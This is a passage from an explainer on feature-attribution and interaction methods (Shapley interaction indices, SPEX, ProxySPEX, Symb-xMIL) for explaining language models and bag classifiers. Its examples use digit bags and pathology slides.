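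A second objection is that Shapley values compare an input with a baseline and were never meant to describe small changes. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but people do use the values that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model about it. In one example, about 20,000 calls to the model would detect its sensitivity to ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided its output cannot change too steeply.

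The theorem shows that attributions from methods with both properties cannot be used to answer certain questions. A gradient can be used to answer one of those questions if the change is small enough. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but methods with both properties exist.

The theorem as stated does not cover deleting an instance from a bag, because an instance is either present or absent. The table of five classifiers gives a similar result for that case. The "exactly one" classifier and the one that ignores both digits have the same Shapley values, so no test based on those values can show whether deleting the 9 changes the output. With a bag, though, the user can find out by deleting the 9 and calling the classifier once more.

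### Scores for pairs of instances

*Interaction indices* extend Shapley values to groups. They build on the part of a group's effect that none of its smaller subgroups explains, known as the Harsanyi dividend:

$$m(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For a pair, the dividend is the interaction defined above. In {8, 8, 9, 9, 3}, the dividends for class 3 are +1 for each of the four pairs of an 8 and a 9, −1 for each of the four sets of three key digits, and +1 for all four key digits together. The negative terms correct for redundancy. The dividends sum to 1, which is the output for the full bag.

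Listing nine dividends is a clumsy way to describe such a simple rule, so the indices summarise them in scores for smaller groups. The Shapley interaction index of a group $S$ is

$$I^{\text{SII}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

For a single instance, this is the Shapley value. For an 8 and a 9 in the five-digit bag, it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

Two alternatives, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, require the user to choose a maximum group size. The Shapley-Taylor index gives groups below that size only their own dividends, and divides the dividend of every group above that size equally among the maximum-size groups within it. Faith-Shap chooses all the scores together so that their sums predict the classifier's outputs as closely as possible, using KernelSHAP's weights. Both methods' scores add up to the change in output from the empty bag to the full one.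 The Shapley interaction index does not guarantee this. For a classifier that needs both digits of {8, 9}, it gives 1/2 to each digit and 1 to the pair, which add up to 2 instead of 1.

The methods give these scores for class 3 in the five-digit bag when the maximum size is two. The last two columns show the outputs predicted by adding up the scores, where the actual outputs are 1 and 0.

| Method | Each 8 or 9 | An 8 with a 9 | Two 8s or two 9s | Prediction for {8, 9} | Prediction for {8, 8} |
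|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | none | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

All three indices show that an 8 and a 9 complement each other and that two identical digits are redundant. They also help with the removal test, where single scores could not show which two digits to delete together. Faith-Shap predicts that deleting both 8s gives an output of −0.1 and that deleting one 8 and one 9 gives 0.9, while Shapley values predict 0.5 in both cases.

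The indices disagree about the size of the same interaction, so a score means little unless the user knows which index produced it. Scores for pairs also cannot distinguish some classifiers that work differently. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a score of 1/3 if a classifier needs three different digits, and it gives the same scores if a classifier adds 1/3 of a point for each pair. Scoring groups of three as well would separate these two classifiers, but the number of groups grows quickly. A bag of 30 digits has 4,060 groups of three, and a slide with 10,000 patches has about 167 billion.

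### Searching for a few interactions among many inputs

The existing software for interaction indices could handle about 20 inputs, according to Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*. Their method avoids listing every group by assuming that only a few groups matter and that those groups are small. It writes the model's outputs as

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, \hat{v}(T)$$

The sign of the term for group $T$ depends on whether the coalition contains an even or odd number of $T$'s members. The "exactly one" classifier therefore needs only a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for the pair.

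SPEX chooses its coalitions with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged messages, so that each group produces its own pattern of sign changes in the outputs. A decoder identifies a group from its strong pattern, subtracts that group's effect and searches the remainder.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on language models, masking words or sentences with a placeholder. They measured how well each explanation predicted the output for 10,000 random masks using $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The linear column shows the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all coalitions equally. The pair index is the Banzhaf version of Faith-Shap.

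| Task | Inputs | SPEX | Best linear method | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |

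The gains over linear methods range from large to slight. On short inputs, an index that lists larger groups does nearly as well as SPEX. For inputs of 8–15 sentences, the version with groups of up to four scored 0.84. Shapley values are not designed to predict outputs when half the words are missing, so KernelSHAP's scores, which were often below zero, do not mean that it estimated those values badly.

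At these settings, SPEX needs 21,504 calls for 12–36 inputs and 43,008 for 974–1,992. The number grows slowly with input size, so the method is most useful for long inputs. For 11 inputs, running all 2,048 coalitions would take fewer calls than SPEX's nominal 16,128.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same $R^2$ with about a tenth of the calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues observed that when a group of inputs interacts in a language model, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In two tasks, when they removed one input from each of the strongest groups, more than 80% of the resulting subgroups were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the model's outputs for random coalitions and extracts the interactions from them. On inputs of up to 512 words, its explanations were on average about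 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model's.

This shortcut makes ProxySPEX likely to miss the kind of interaction that does not show up in Shapley values at all. In the "exactly one" classifier, the pair matters but neither digit has an average effect, so splitting first on either digit does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do badly when interactions are not nested. They measured the nesting in language and image-text models, and bag classifiers may behave differently.

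ProxySHAP, a successor introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), also fits trees but calculates the chosen index directly from them, whereas ProxySPEX first extracts coefficients whose number can grow as $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$. According to the review of related methods in *CUBE* (2025), ProxySHAP also corrects for the error left by the trees.

Slides would still be difficult. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls for $n$ inputs, so a slide with 10,000 patches would need about 270,000 to 1.1 million calls. With 300 regions, a slide would need about 5,000 to 20,000, which is feasible for a fast classifier working on stored embeddings.

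### Checking interactions against known answers

Predicting outputs for new coalitions tests an explanation as a whole but does not show that each interaction is real. For each Wikipedia question, people had marked the sentences needed to answer it. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of sentences in them that people had marked. At every number of calls, this share was higher for SPEX than for two indices that covered groups of up to three.

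This measures plausibility, since the model may have used other sentences. It is also a weak test of interaction, because a group gets the top score when people marked all of its sentences, even if those sentences affect the output independently.

Changing the input gives more direct evidence. Kang and colleagues gave a small language model a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence hurt the model's accuracy, but does not confirm any particular interaction within it.

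Removal tests can also use the interactions to choose which inputs to delete together. Butler and colleagues searched their fitted model for the group of inputs whose removal should change the output most. Deleting those groups changed the real output over 20% more than deleting the inputs with the largest linear coefficients.

### Logical rules over tissue types

*Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to bag classifiers and groups the instances first to keep the number of coalitions small. On a slide, the groups are tissue types. Three types give only eight coalitions, each consisting of all the patches of the chosen types. The method then compares the classifier's outputs on these coalitions with 39 logical rules, such as "tumour and normal" or "not normal". Each rule is true or false for each coalition, and its *alignment score* is the correlation between these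 truth values and the outputs.

The first experiment tested whether the method could recover rules planted in bags of digits. A transformer learned each rule with 99.99% accuracy. The digits formed three groups: 4s, 7s and all others.

| Planted rule | Score of the planted rule | Score of the next best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a 4 and a 7 | 0.951 | 0.761 |
| Contains a 4 or a 7 | 0.992 | 0.675 |
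| If it contains a 4, it contains a 7 | 0.967 | 0.779 |

The planted rule came first in all three cases. An older method, Symbolic XAI, compares the rules with Harsanyi dividends rather than with the outputs, and it recovered only the third rule.

A fairly high score does not confirm a rule. Even for a classifier that follows "4 and 7" perfectly, the wrong runner-up rule "4, and either a 7 or another digit" would score about 0.75. The list also has no rule for "exactly one of the two". For a classifier that follows that rule, the best score would be 0.58, for "4 or 7", so a low best score may mean that the right rule is missing from the list.

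When Luo and colleagues first trained the classifiers only on bags of 30 digits, accuracy on small bags fell to as low as 15%, and the explanations were unstable. Training on bags of 1 to 30 digits raised the lowest accuracy above 92%. On lymph-node slides, however, training with varied bag sizes made little difference to the explanations.

For those slides, from CAMELYON16, Luo and colleagues used pathologists' outlines to label each patch as tumour, normal or mixed. The classifiers separated slides with and without cancer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. Yet when Luo and colleagues grouped the 160 slides with cancer by their alignment scores, four patterns emerged:

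| Slides | Most common best rule | Meaning for the prediction of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | Mixed or tumour | either type is enough |
| 41 | If normal, then mixed | normal tissue counts against cancer unless mixed patches are present |
| 26 | Not normal | normal tissue counts against cancer |
| 25 | Normal or mixed | normal tissue alone is enough |

The normal patches in the last pattern do push the classifier towards predicting cancer, even though the pattern suggests an error. To test this, Luo and colleagues inserted normal patches from these 25 slides into similar slides without cancer, and the classifier changed its prediction to cancer in 21 of 25 cases.

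Luo and colleagues suspect that the patches contain a misleading signal unrelated to cancer. The experiment does not establish this, because the annotators' outlines may have missed some tumour. On another slide, they had marked only one of two similar-looking pieces of tissue. If the inserted patches contain unmarked cancer cells, the error is in the labels rather than the classifier. A pathologist could check by examining the patches.

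Luo and colleagues also used five tissue types, and therefore 32 coalitions, to study a classifier that predicts human papillomavirus in head and neck tumours. They divided patients by whether their alignment scores resembled those of infected patients. This division separated survival times slightly better than actual infection status did (p = 0.04 versus p = 0.06). But random divisions with the same mix of infected and uninfected patients did about as well 9% of the time, and Luo and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

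### Readability

Interactions can be hard to understand even after a method has found them. For film reviews of 1,024–2,047 words, SPEX found an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words but still a long list. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its full accuracy. A heatmap cannot easily show interactions, because a pair of distant patches needs a link as well as a colour. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both acknowledge that people find interactions harder to interpret than single scores.

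Symb-xMIL is much easier to read because it can give one rule per slide. But it treats all patches of one tissue type as a unit, so it cannot detect when two kinds of tumour patch matter only together. It also needs reliable tissue labels, which many slide collections lack.

The best rule also depends on which rules the user includes. When Luo and colleagues removed every rule containing "not", 98.5% of the slides stayed in the same group, but for some of them the best rule changed from "not normal" to "mixed or tumour". A pathologist would learn that healthy tissue counts against cancer from the first rule but not from the second, which does not include healthy tissue.
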